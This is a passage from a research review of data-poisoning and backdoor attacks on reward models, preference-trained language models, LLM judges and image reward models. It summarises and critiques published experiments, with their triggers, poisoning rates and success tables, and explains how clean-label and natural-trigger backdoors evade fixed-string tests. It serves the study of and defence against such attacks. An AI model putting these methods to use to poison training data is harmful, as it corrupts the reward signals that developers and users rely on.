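Nika and colleagues' comparison of the two methods has the same problem. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to reward-model training, as the target moves away from the starting policy. The ratio they derive has the same "− n" in its numerator, so it is uninformative when clean data are plentiful and the target is not very distant. They reply that attackers' targets usually are distant. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker *needs* to add a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset. But the bounds that grow with n give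 a number of pairs that is sufficient, and an attacker may need far fewer.

### Measured attacks without a trigger

The smallest measured attack of this kind changed far fewer labels than such bounds suggest are needed. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, flipped labels to promote or demote one chosen outcome against the alternatives. (The first author is not the Wu of *reWordBench*.) They tested control of simulated robots and video games, product recommendation, and text. In the text experiment, they trained a reward model based on LLaMA-7B on about 30,000 pairs of answers compared for harmfulness. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a 100% success rate both for promoting the answer that a clean model scored lowest and for demoting the one it scored highest, while test accuracy hardly fell.

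This was a single run, and Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the result largely to the dataset, which contains many identical answers to a limited set of prompts. A few flips can then all push in the same direction, which is the high-overlap case in Yang and colleagues' condition. The attack was weaker elsewhere. In one simulated robot task, success passed 60% with 5% of labels flipped and reached about 90% with 10%. In two others, it was only just over 50% even with 10% flipped.

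They also trained a chatbot against the poisoned text reward model. Without an attack, the chatbot gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. The attack's success rate was 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%. The defences they tried did not reliably stop the attacks. These results show that a small number of false labels can have large, narrow effects on a reward model, although the attacks are not backdoors.

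### Percentage or absolute number

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is the largest test of whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. The researchers pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

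Results were similar for supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. For GPT-3.5-turbo and a trigger that switched its answers into German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to exceed 80% success at all three dataset sizes. A curve fitted to those runs implies that the hundredfold increase in data requires only about five more poisoned examples, though Souly and colleagues warn that the form of such curves is sensitive to the choice of data.

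This is close to what ln(c/f) predicts when c is zero, as it was here because the clean examples did not contain the trigger. The results that differ from the prediction also fit the limits of the calculation. When the researchers lowered a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. When they put all the poisoned data first and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell almost to zero. So clean data without the trigger can weaken a backdoor through shared weights, and the order of the training data affects whether the backdoor survives.

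The near-constant number of poisoned examples does not hold for every backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden calls to software tools, covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. In its own summary of the pretraining study, Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

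Neither study trained on preference pairs, so the numbers probably do not transfer directly. A poisoned pretraining document contained hundreds of gibberish tokens, each of which the model learned from, while a preference pair supplies a single comparison. Producing gibberish is also simpler than reversing a ranking. The fine-tuning experiments are a better guide because the model had to respond differently to the same kind of request depending on whether the trigger was present.

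The reason for the result probably does apply to reward models. If honest pairs never contain the trigger, adding more of them provides little direct evidence against the backdoor, whatever the form of training. The practical stakes are different, though, because preference datasets are small. In a set of 42,400 pairs, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.6%, a share that a few dishonest annotators could supply, whereas the same share of a pretraining corpus would be an enormous amount of text. Experiments that raise the poisoning rate on a single dataset, as Rando and Tramèr did, cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters, because the two rise together. A direct test would add the same number of flipped pairs to clean datasets of very different sizes and train a reward model on each.

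## Experiments on reward models with fixed triggers

Two studies from 2023 planted fixed triggers in reward models and measured the effect on held-out preference pairs. Shen and colleagues put the trigger in an answer, while Rando and Tramèr put it in the prompt. In both studies, poisoning at most 1% of the training pairs made the reward models misjudge most triggered test pairs but barely changed their accuracy on ordinary pairs. These reward models are small and old by current standards, and later work has mostly tested language models that act as judges.

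### Praise as a trigger in the answer

Shen and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of four datasets of human judgements, which covered answers to StackExchange questions, machine translations (WMT), summaries (RealSumm) and paraphrases of Twitter posts. They used two sizes of model, one based on GPT-2 with about 0.1 billion parameters and the other on LLaMA-7B. In 1% of the training pairs, they inserted a trigger into the rejected answer and relabelled that answer as preferred. One trigger was a single word of praise, and the other was a short sentence complimenting the question. The success rates below are the share of test pairs in which the model preferred the rejected answer once it contained the trigger.

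| Reward model and trigger | StackExchange | WMT | RealSumm | Twitter | Average success rate | Average clean accuracy (unpoisoned model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, word | 88.6% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.2% | 68.6% (70.2%) |
| GPT-2, sentence | 89.1% | 90.3% | 87.4% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 68.1% (70.2%) |
| LLaMA-7B, word | 84.3% | 86.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 85.5% | 74.6% (75.3%) |
| LLaMA-7B, sentence | 86.9% | 91.0% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 75.2% (75.3%) |

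The paper gives GPT-2's average success rate with the sentence trigger as 89.7%, but the figures for the four datasets average 89.2%. It also gives GPT-2's average clean accuracy with the word trigger as 68.1%, but the four figures average 68.6%.

LLaMA-7B is more than 50 times the size of this GPT-2, yet their average success rates differ by less than a percentage point. Larger models were more robust to altered characters and words in the same paper's tests, but not to a planted trigger.

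Triggers with similar success rates can reverse different shares of a model's correct judgements, because the models differ in baseline accuracy. For the LLaMA-7B models, the word trigger raised the success rate from 33.5% to 84.3% on StackExchange and from 17.2% to 87.6% on Twitter. By the calculation used earlier for the four-dataset average, the word reversed about 76% of the correct judgements on StackExchange and 85% on Twitter, a wider gap than the one between the success rates.

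The LLaMA-7B model poisoned with the sentence scored 88.7% on clean Twitter pairs, against 83.5% for the unpoisoned model, which looks wrong. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the model by five points, and the same attack lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.0 points on the other three datasets. If the loss on Twitter was similar, the average clean accuracy was about 73.4%, which is 1.9 points below the unpoisoned model instead of 0.1. Two of the unpoisoned baselines also differ from those elsewhere in the paper. WMT is 70.9% and RealSumm is 79.8%, against 78.0% and 72.1% in the main results, so the two columns may have been swapped. Neither problem changes the broad finding, but about two points is a better estimate of the loss in clean accuracy than almost zero.

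The lack of an unpoisoned control is more serious, because praise might raise an answer's score by itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) later rewrote answers to flatter the user while trying to keep everything else the same, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Four reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as people did, roughly half the time. This suggests that flattery alone does little to raise an answer's score.

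The phrases in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* had a larger effect. On harmlessness pairs, they reversed between 27% and 76% of correct judgements, depending on the reward model. At those rates, an unpoisoned LLaMA-7B model with an accuracy of 75.3% would prefer the rejected answer in 45% to 82% of triggered pairs. If the upper figure applied, the backdoor would account for almost none of the 85.5%. But that figure probably overstates the effect of praise, since those researchers also attached a warning to the better answer and tried up to five combinations of phrases. Most of the 85.5% therefore probably comes from the poisoning.

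### A trigger in the prompt

Rando and Tramèr used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which people picked the less harmful of two answers. They chose training pairs at random, added a secret word to the end of each prompt and flipped the label, so that the more harmful answer counted as preferred. They built the reward models from LLaMA-2 networks with 7 and 13 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on data that included the poisoned examples. They say the attack also works if the fine-tuning data are clean.

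Their text gives the lowest poisoning rate as "0.05% (N=212)". This should read 0.5%, the figure in their introduction and tables, because they also equate 4,253 pairs with 10%. The misprint would make the attack appear to need only a tenth as much poisoned data as it did.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | 7B clean accuracy | 7B triggered accuracy | 13B clean accuracy | 13B triggered accuracy |
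|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Adding the trigger changed the accuracy of the unpoisoned models by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, so the poisoning caused the falls at higher rates.

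The first 212 poisoned pairs lowered the 7B model's triggered accuracy by 31 points, and the next 4,000 or so lowered it by another 15. Accuracy could not fall much further above a 5% poisoning rate, since a model that inverts every ranking would still score about 26%. However, Rando and Tramèr's plots show that the margins of the reversed rankings kept growing for models of both sizes as the poisoning rate rose.

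The results do not change smoothly as the poisoning rate rises. Doubling the number of poisoned pairs from 212 to 425 made no difference to the 7B model. At 3% the larger model was 8.7 points worse than the smaller one under the trigger, but at 0.5% it was 2.6 points better. Sampling error of about two points is too small to explain the gap at 3%, but chance differences between training runs may explain it, as each entry comes from a single model. Rando and Tramèr found no clear sign that size protects a reward model and said that larger ones would need testing.

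They also trained 7B models with six other triggers: a single symbol, two nonsense strings, a phrase describing the harmful aim, a run of question marks and a long compound word. All six produced a similar fall in triggered accuracy. The symbol and the question marks probably occur in some clean prompts, so the trigger apparently does not have to be absent from the clean data. It may be enough that clean prompts seldom end with it.

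Rando and Tramèr tested whether the choice of pairs mattered by comparing random poisoning with two alternatives. They poisoned either the pairs whose answers differed most in harm, as scored by a clean reward model, or only conversations about murder. The table gives the triggered accuracy of the 7B models.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs | Largest difference in harm | Murder only |
|---|---|---|---|
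| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | Not tested |

Neither alternative worked consistently better than random poisoning. Both worked less well at 0.5% and better at 3%, and from 4% upwards all three performed almost the same.

Models that had seen the trigger only with murder also reversed their rankings on the other kinds of harm in the test pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found reversals on factual questions too. It tested Rando and Tramèr's model with 10% poisoning on pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Without the trigger, the model preferred the truthful answer in 63.6% of pairs, and the trigger reversed 96.9% of those judgements. For example, when the question was which US state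 produces the most peaches, the trigger moved the model's preference from California to Georgia.

All the poisoned training pairs concerned harmlessness. If the model had only learned to score harmful content higher after the trigger, its scores for answers about peaches should not have changed. More likely, it learned to invert its score, whatever the score was based on. The score may not have been based on truth, because the correct answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from language models, and the two probably also differ in style.

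### Comparing the two studies

Shen and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the task, the network and the trigger, so their results show that the attack works on several kinds of data. Rando and Tramèr used one dataset and varied the poisoning rate, which shows how the effect grows with the amount of poisoned data. Neither study moved the same trigger from the prompt to an answer.

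At 1% poisoning, Shen and colleagues' LLaMA-7B models misjudged 85.5% of pairs with the word trigger, and Rando and Tramèr's 7B model misjudged 57.7%. The two designs have different ceilings, as explained earlier, so these figures overstate the advantage of the answer-side attack. As a share of correct judgements reversed, they are about 81% and 66%. The remaining gap may exist because a network can add a bonus for a word more easily than it can invert its whole ranking, because the praise helped, or because the training data were different. The experiments cannot separate these causes.

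Both studies also leave open how current reward models would respond. The largest network had 13 billion parameters, and the preferences in the harmlessness labels seem to differ somewhat from those of newer models. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, two recent Skywork reward models, which score among the best on the standard benchmark RewardBench, agreed with those labels on only 61.9% and 63.8% of test pairs. The old poisoned model, trained on the same kind of data, agreed on 73.9%. Current reward models often learn from mixtures of datasets, such as the Skywork collection used to train the four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. It is unknown whether a few hundred flipped pairs would have the same effect in such a mixture.

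No published study appears to have repeated either experiment on a current reward model. *GREAT* uses families of natural phrases instead of fixed triggers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a related test with DPO, which has no separate reward model. Its researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs for the language models Pythia and Qwen. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the planted behaviour was an unrequested negative opinion of AI.

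Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. On new prompts, however, Pythia produced such answers only 30% of the time and Qwen 7%. DPO makes one answer more likely relative to another, so a model can prefer an answer to its alternative and still rarely write it. Because the high figure comes from training pairs, it also does not show how well the planted preference carried over to new pairs, which is what the 2023 studies measured.

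### Language models as judges

Developers now often get scores from a language model that reads an answer and writes a verdict. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on these judges, lists benchmarking, safety filtering and reinforcement learning among their uses. Some judges score each answer, and others pick the better of two. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in both kinds.

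For their main experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chatbot, as a judge on 100,000 examples of answers with marks from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10% of the examples by adding a trigger to the answer and making sure its mark was 5. They also trained a second chatbot to include the trigger in everything it wrote. The judge then marked this chatbot's answers to 80 questions. The answers were poor, with an average mark below 2 from GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model used as the reference. The table shows the judge's attack success rate, which is the share of answers it marked 5, before and after poisoning.

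| What the attacker controls | Rare word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text only, in examples that already had a 5 | 0% → 1.3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The text and marks of a random set of examples | 0% → 25.0% | 13.8% → 85.0% | 0% → 10.0% |
| The text, the marks and the choice of examples, all with marks below 5 | 0% → 93.8% | 5.0% → 62.5% | 5.0% → 87.5% |

When the attacker controlled only the text, the attack almost always failed. The poisoned examples deserved their 5s, so the judge could predict the mark from the quality of the answer and gained little from learning the trigger. The rare word still raised the average mark from 1.3 to 2.3. This one-point rise, a fifth of the five-point scale, is the "20% score inflation" in the paper's abstract. The average mark fell slightly with the other two triggers.

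Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes more severe as the attacker's access increases. The results only partly support this, since the style trigger worked better in a random set of examples than in a chosen one. Tong and colleagues also compare the three levels of access to planting text on the web, working as a malicious annotator and distributing poisoned model weights. This comparison is debatable because annotators can see which answers are bad, so they could give high marks to those alone, as in the last row. In both 2023 studies, every poisoned label likewise contradicted the original judgement.

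The size of the gap between the last two rows is puzzling. The trigger always went with a 5 in both cases, and since the original marks were spread evenly, about 80% of the examples in the random set had a mark that contradicted the quality of the answer. The calculation in the theory section gives no reason to expect success rates as far apart as 25.0% and 93.8%. Sampling error with 80 questions is roughly ten points, too small to explain the difference. Variation between training runs could explain part of it. Tong and colleagues state that they averaged their main results over three runs, but every success rate corresponds to a whole number of the 80 questions, as it would if each came from a single run.

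It is also unclear whether the "before" figures are a proper control. According to the text, they come from an unpoisoned judge scoring answers that contain the trigger. According to the results caption, neither model was poisoned, in which case the answers would have had no trigger. This matters especially for the style trigger, because language-model judges are more easily swayed by style than reward models are. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time.

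The remaining tests used the rare word and let the attacker choose the examples. At 1% poisoning, or about 1,000 examples, the average mark rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81.2% of answers received a 5, though the paper's introduction gives 76.4%. The judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell by about five points. At 10% poisoning, the attack also worked on judges based on Qwen1.5-7B (90.0% success rate) and Llama-3-8B (78.8%). The success rate was 93.8% with the word in the answer, but only 67.5% with it in the marking guide and 60.0% with it in the instruction.

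Judges that compare two answers are the most similar to a reward model. Tong and colleagues asked such a judge to choose between answers from the attacker's chatbot and from Gemma-9B, an open model from Google. The table shows how often the judge chose the attacker's chatbot and how often its clean verdicts matched the reference.

| What the attacker controls | Chose the attacker's chatbot | Clean accuracy |
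|---|---|---|
| The text only | 18.8% → 31.2% | 78.8% → 65.0% |
| The text and marks of a random set | 27.5% → 25.0% | 78.8% → 43.8% |
| The text, the marks and the choice of examples | 22.5% → 95.0% | 78.8% → 53.8% |

Clean accuracy falls by 25 points in the last row, although the paper describes the loss as slight. Random guessing would match the reference half the time. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal that something was wrong with this judge, but the backdoored reward models of 2023 would have passed such a test.

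The damage to clean accuracy may be specific to how Tong and colleagues trained the pairwise judge, because two other systems in their study largely kept theirs. One was a small Llama model that screens prompts for safety. With 10% of its training data poisoned, it passed 82.9% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger, up from 45.0% without poisoning, while its clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. The other system ranked search results. After poisoning, it put the passage with the trigger first in 96.9% of 6,980 searches, up from 0.7%, and its ordinary ranking score dropped only from 0.226 to 0.205.

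## Experiments with natural-looking triggers and correct labels

In the 2023 attacks, every poisoned pair contained the same odd word or phrase and had a visibly wrong label, and both were evidence of poisoning. Later studies remove one of these signs. Some keep the wrong labels but use a trigger that many different sentences share, such as an angry tone. Others use labels that an honest annotator would give and hide the poison in images that look ordinary.

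### An emotion as the trigger

*GREAT* studies backdoors triggered by anger. The attacker wants the trained model to answer violent requests whenever the user sounds angry, even if the wording never appeared in the training data. The researchers added angry sentences to violent prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and flipped the labels. They trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with DPO, at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%.

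Their attack success rate is the share of triggered violent requests that the trained model answers harmfully, as judged by GPT-4.1. They compared three kinds of trigger: Rando and Tramèr's fixed word, angry phrases drawn at random, and angry phrases picked to represent the whole class. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model. The phrase-based attacks used 100 different phrases at 1% poisoning and 2,000 at 10%.

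| Poisoning rate and trigger | Trigger from training | New angry phrases | Angry phrases on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, fixed word | 71.0% | 47.8% | 44.1% |
| 1%, random phrases | 66.6% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| 1%, representative phrases | 69.3% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| 10%, fixed word | 87.4% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 10%, random phrases | 82.6% | 63.4% | 59.0% |
| 10%, representative phrases | 86.1% | 85.6% | 86.9% |

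With representative phrases, the backdoor worked as well on new wordings as on old ones, so the model had learned to respond to anger rather than to particular sentences. The backdoor partly carried over to new phrases even when every poisoned pair contained the same angry sentence. At 1% poisoning, training with one representative sentence gave a success rate of 68.9% on that sentence and 60.7% on new angry phrases. Fear also worked as a trigger. In Llama-3.2-3B with 10% poisoning, new fearful phrases succeeded 79.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a model trained on the fixed word.

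Much of the success may have nothing to do with anger as a trigger. The fixed-word model was never trained on an angry phrase paired with a flipped label, yet it answered about half of the angry violent requests harmfully. Perhaps other added text also triggered its backdoor, or perhaps it often answered violent requests even without a trigger. If the fixed-word model serves as a rough control, training on angry phrases raised the success rate by about 24 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 34 at 10%.

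The comparison does not include an unpoisoned model, which would be a better control. The researchers do report a rate of unintended harm on 200 other prompts, made up of 50 violent requests without a trigger and 150 ordinary requests. At 10% poisoning with representative phrases, this rate was 28.1%, or about 56 harmful answers. Since only 50 of the prompts were violent, at least six of these answers must have come from ordinary requests. The rate combines both kinds of request, so we cannot tell from it how often the model answered violent requests without a trigger.

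Random phrases did 22 points worse than representative ones on new phrases in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 7 points worse in the much smaller OPT-1.3B. The advantage of representative phrases is also larger than one might expect, because the researchers drew the 2,000 random phrases from a collection of about 4,700, which should already have covered the class well.

For two of the models, the researchers also trained a reward model on the poisoned pairs and then used PPO. In Llama-3.2-3B at 10% poisoning, new angry phrases worked as triggers 75.4% of the time, compared with 81.2% with DPO. The researchers measured only the chatbot's answers, not the reward model's scores. The poisoned data was also used in supervised fine-tuning, so the chatbot may have learned part of the behaviour before the reward model scored anything.

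### A trigger that changes with the prompt

An earlier attack, *AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025; first described in 2024), used a language model to reword each poisoned prompt while keeping its meaning, so that every prompt had its own trigger. The attacker again flipped the labels. No phrase repeats across the rewordings, but they share subtle features that another language model can learn to recognise.

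The researchers poisoned between 1% and 5% of about 75,000 preference pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful answers, and used DPO to train models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An unpoisoned reward model then scored each model's answers to 512 prompts with and without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the trigger lowered the score by more than a cutoff. The cutoff was one standard deviation above the average difference for an unpoisoned model. If those differences follow a bell curve, an unpoisoned model would pass the cutoff about 16% of the time. As a check, GPT-4 also rated the answers for harm.

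| Poisoning rate | Fixed sentence, reward model as judge | Reworded prompt, reward model as judge | Fixed sentence, GPT-4 as judge | Reworded prompt, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 29% | 51% | 26% |
| 3% | 58% | 46% | 52% | 46% |
| 4% | 61% | 49% | 66% | 50% |
| 5% | 63% | 57% | 64% | 53% |

The fixed sentence was more effective than the reworded prompts at every poisoning rate, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the two kinds of trigger as comparably effective. As judged by the reward model, the reworded prompts needed 5% poisoning to match the fixed sentence at 3%. This is plausible, since a model can learn a repeated sentence more easily than a subtle pattern. Simply rewriting prompts in an informal style did not reliably produce a backdoor, so a model may not learn a property from a few thousand pairs even if people would recognise it at once.

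Many rewordings of a prompt could activate the backdoor. The researchers took prompts on which the attack had worked and generated 100 new versions of each. About 40% to 60% of these also worked, and the rate was still above 40% when nearly all the versions differed from one another. For the informal style, 10% to 20% worked, which is about what the cutoff would produce by chance. The triggers, which the researchers had developed with Mistral 7B, also worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B.

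Rewording a prompt doesn't change the request, so a stable reward model should rank the answers as before. But *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found that unpoisoned reward models also change their rankings under some paraphrases, so a reversal after rewording is weak evidence of poisoning without a control. Anger in a message, unlike rewording, gives information about the user, so it could justify a calmer or more cautious answer. It does not make a harmful answer to a violent request better than a refusal.

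### Correct labels and a misleading encoder

Clean-label poisoning removes the other visible sign of an attack, the incorrect label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring how clean-label an attack is by how often a human would agree with the labels in the data. Most studies instead treat an attack as either clean-label or not, and take small changes to an example as a sign that people would still agree with its label.

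The clearest example for reward models is BadReward, an attack on text-to-image models described in *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

A reward model for images often has two parts. An encoder, trained earlier on a large collection of images and text, turns the picture into a list of numbers. A smaller network then turns the numbers and the prompt into a score. Developers often freeze the encoder, which means that they leave its weights unchanged and train only the smaller network on preference pairs:

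score = h(prompt, g(image))

Here g is the frozen encoder and h is the part that learns. The only information h gets about a picture is g's output. If g gives two pictures nearly the same numbers, they will normally get nearly the same score, however different they look to a person.

Suppose a picture looks like a bowl of apples, but the encoder represents it almost as it would represent strawberries. An annotator compares it with a worse picture of fruit and correctly chooses the apples. The reward model receives the encoder's representation, so from enough such pairs it learns to prefer strawberries to other fruit when the prompt asks for fruit. It then favours real pictures of strawberries in the same way.

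Correct labels gave much more protection in Tong and colleagues' experiments on language-model judges, because answer quality already explained the scores. In BadReward, the encoder's representation doesn't match what the annotator saw, so the attacker's concept can help predict the annotator's choice. The word "fruit" is also common, but unpoisoned pairs that contain it would counteract the poison only if annotators regularly rejected images of strawberries.

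Duan and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker:

- One controls the labels and can add complete preference pairs, in which the preferred picture openly shows the target concept. This attacker needs no access to the image model or the reward model.
- The other can only submit prompts and pictures, and honest annotators supply the labels. This attacker has to know the design of the reward model and have a copy of its encoder, which is realistic if the developer uses an open one such as CLIP or BLIP. If the developer uses DPO, the attacker needs the image model's own encoder instead.

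Three annotators judged each of 120 altered pairs, as a check that people would give the intended labels. The majority preferred the altered picture to the poorer one in 91.7% of pairs and flagged only 0.8% as odd. Statistical detectors also missed most of the poisoned pairs. By the formula in the theory section, a split of 91.7% to 8.3% would give a margin of ln(91.7/8.3), or about +2.4, in favour of the attacker's concept, which is easily enough for the attack to work. The study was small, though, and did not test whether AI annotators would make the same choices.

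### Reward scores and finished pictures

The experiments used about 44,900 human preference pairs, of which 2%, or roughly 900, were poisoned. Each attack linked an ordinary word or phrase in the prompt to a concept that the prompt did not ask for. The first table shows how often the reward models scored a picture with the concept above one without it when the trigger was in the prompt, before and after clean-label poisoning.

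| Trigger and concept | Reward model based on CLIP | Reward model based on BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident", blood | 25.8% → 97.6% | 7.8% → 89.8% |
| "attractive lady", black skin | 43.7% → 96.8% | 35.2% → 98.4% |
| "CEO", baldness | 49.2% → 95.3% | 34.9% → 94.5% |
| "fruit", strawberries | 55.5% → 100% | 52.3% → 98.4% |
| "cat", anime style | 45.3% → 91.4% | 38.2% → 88.3% |
| "old", glasses | 50.8% → 89.8% | 53.9% → 89.1% |

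The effects are large, and the unpoisoned reward models provide a control that several text studies lack. The unpoisoned models usually ranked the bloody pictures lower, and poisoning reversed that preference. However, every prompt in this test contained the trigger, so the results do not show whether the poisoned model also favours strawberries when the prompt is about something else. If it does, the fault is a general preference rather than a backdoor.

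The second table covers only the finished pictures. Duan and colleagues trained two image models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD 3.5). They trained each with DPO, which has no separate reward model, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several pictures generated for the same prompt. The percentages are the share of pictures that contained the concept according to at least two of three AI judges.

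| Concept | SDXL, clean | SDXL, GRPO | SDXL, DPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, GRPO | SD 3.5, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 3.1% | 60.9% | 51.6% | 4.7% | 92.6% | 40.6% |
| Black skin | 2.3% | 52.4% | 87.5% | 1.6% | 67.6% | 87.5% |
| Baldness | 4.8% | 62.5% | 53.9% | 9.4% | 64.8% | 92.2% |
| Strawberries | 9.4% | 85.9% | 78.9% | 6.3% | 89.8% | 96.9% |
| Anime style | 3.9% | 53.1% | 82.8% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 15.6% |
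| Glasses | 26.6% | 84.4% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 87.5% | 92.2% |

The paper's headline success rate of 96.88% appears twice in this table, for glasses in SDXL and strawberries in SD 3.5. Both results come from DPO, so neither is evidence about a reward model. The highest rate with a reward model is 92.58%, for blood in SD 3.5. The two 96.88% results also have different baselines, because SDXL already drew glasses in more than a quarter of its pictures for the trigger "old".

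Each image model has only one clean column, but DPO and GRPO on honest data would produce different models, so the clean figures probably describe the image models before preference training. A model trained only on the honest pairs would be a stricter control, though honest training is unlikely to explain increases of 50 points or more.

The anime results show that corrupted scores do not always change what the image model draws. Both reward models strongly preferred anime cats after poisoning, but SD 3.5 drew them in only 2.0% of pictures after GRPO. The clean model had drawn none in 256 attempts. Duan and colleagues suggest that GRPO had almost no anime pictures to reward, so it could not make them more common. An attack that trained the same model directly on poisoned pictures reached 63.3%. Testing only the finished pictures could therefore miss a badly corrupted reward model, which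 might do more damage to an image model that can draw anime.

### The same idea in models that describe images

Correct labels can also fail to protect models that read images and answer in text. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) slightly altered images in the preference data and left every prompt, answer and label correct. After DPO, the models gave false answers about new, unaltered images, such as calling a red traffic light green. With 2% of the data poisoned, the traffic-light attack succeeded 98.0% of the time in Qwen3-VL-2B, compared with 1.0% after training on clean data.

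The natural subject of the image plays a role similar to the trigger in a usual backdoor, except that nobody has to add it. Jian and Yang also compared their clean-label attack with flipping labels, and it worked about as well on the three tasks they reported. Flipping gave success rates of 83.8%, 64.0% and 98.5%, and the clean-label attack gave 79.8%, 66.5% and 98.0%.

Unlike BadReward, their attack does not work by making the encoder confuse two images. When they tried that approach, it succeeded only 1.8% to 12.5% of the time. The weakness that Duan and colleagues found may therefore depend on how the developer uses the encoder. A reward model that trains only a small network on top of a frozen encoder has few other ways to tell the images apart, whereas a model that generates text has to learn a more detailed response. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

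### Where a backdoor ends and a learned bias begins

A reward model could easily come to prefer strawberries by accident, whereas a rare nonsense word that reverses a ranking is hard to explain as anything but a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, the line between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial" and no test can separate them. They trained an image classifier on correctly labelled cat pictures to which they had added hats, and it then tended to call other things cats when they wore hats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could change an ordinary classifier's answer to "tennis ball", even though nobody had tampered with its training data.

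Reward models have many accidental preferences. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied one feature of an answer at a time, the models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time, and across all the features tested they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. The researchers linked these preferences to patterns in the training data. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines bias against African American Language, which appears in many sentences without an attacker planting it. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) applies the kind of test used for triggers in answers, checking whether a reward model's preferences shift when a short statement of the speaker's gender or race precedes an answer.

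A planted preference and an accidental one can have the same effect on a reward model's scores, and therefore on a policy trained on those scores. If an investigator removes the suspect pairs, retrains the reward model and finds that the preference disappears, those pairs caused it. This doesn't prove intent, because a careless annotator or a skewed set of prompts could have produced the same pairs. A developer who wants reliable scores needs to fix the fault in either case, and the cause matters mainly for deciding which data to remove and whom to trust in future.

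Natural triggers also complicate the definition of consistency. The reversal rate depends on one answer in each pair being better. But a good picture of strawberries is an acceptable response to a request for fruit, so preferring it to an equally good picture of apples is not an error in any single pair. The fault is that the poisoned models made this choice 98% to 100% of the time, while the unpoisoned ones made it slightly more than half the time. To detect this skew, researchers have to measure preferences over many pairs of similarly good answers.

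### What a fixed string would miss

Adding a fixed string to prompts is a reasonable test for Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, but it would probably miss the ones described here. In *GREAT*, the planted behaviour depends on both an angry tone and a violent request. A neutral string adds no anger, and an angry sentence would reveal little if the tester added it only to harmless questions. The reworded prompts in *AdvBDGen* share no string that a tester could add.

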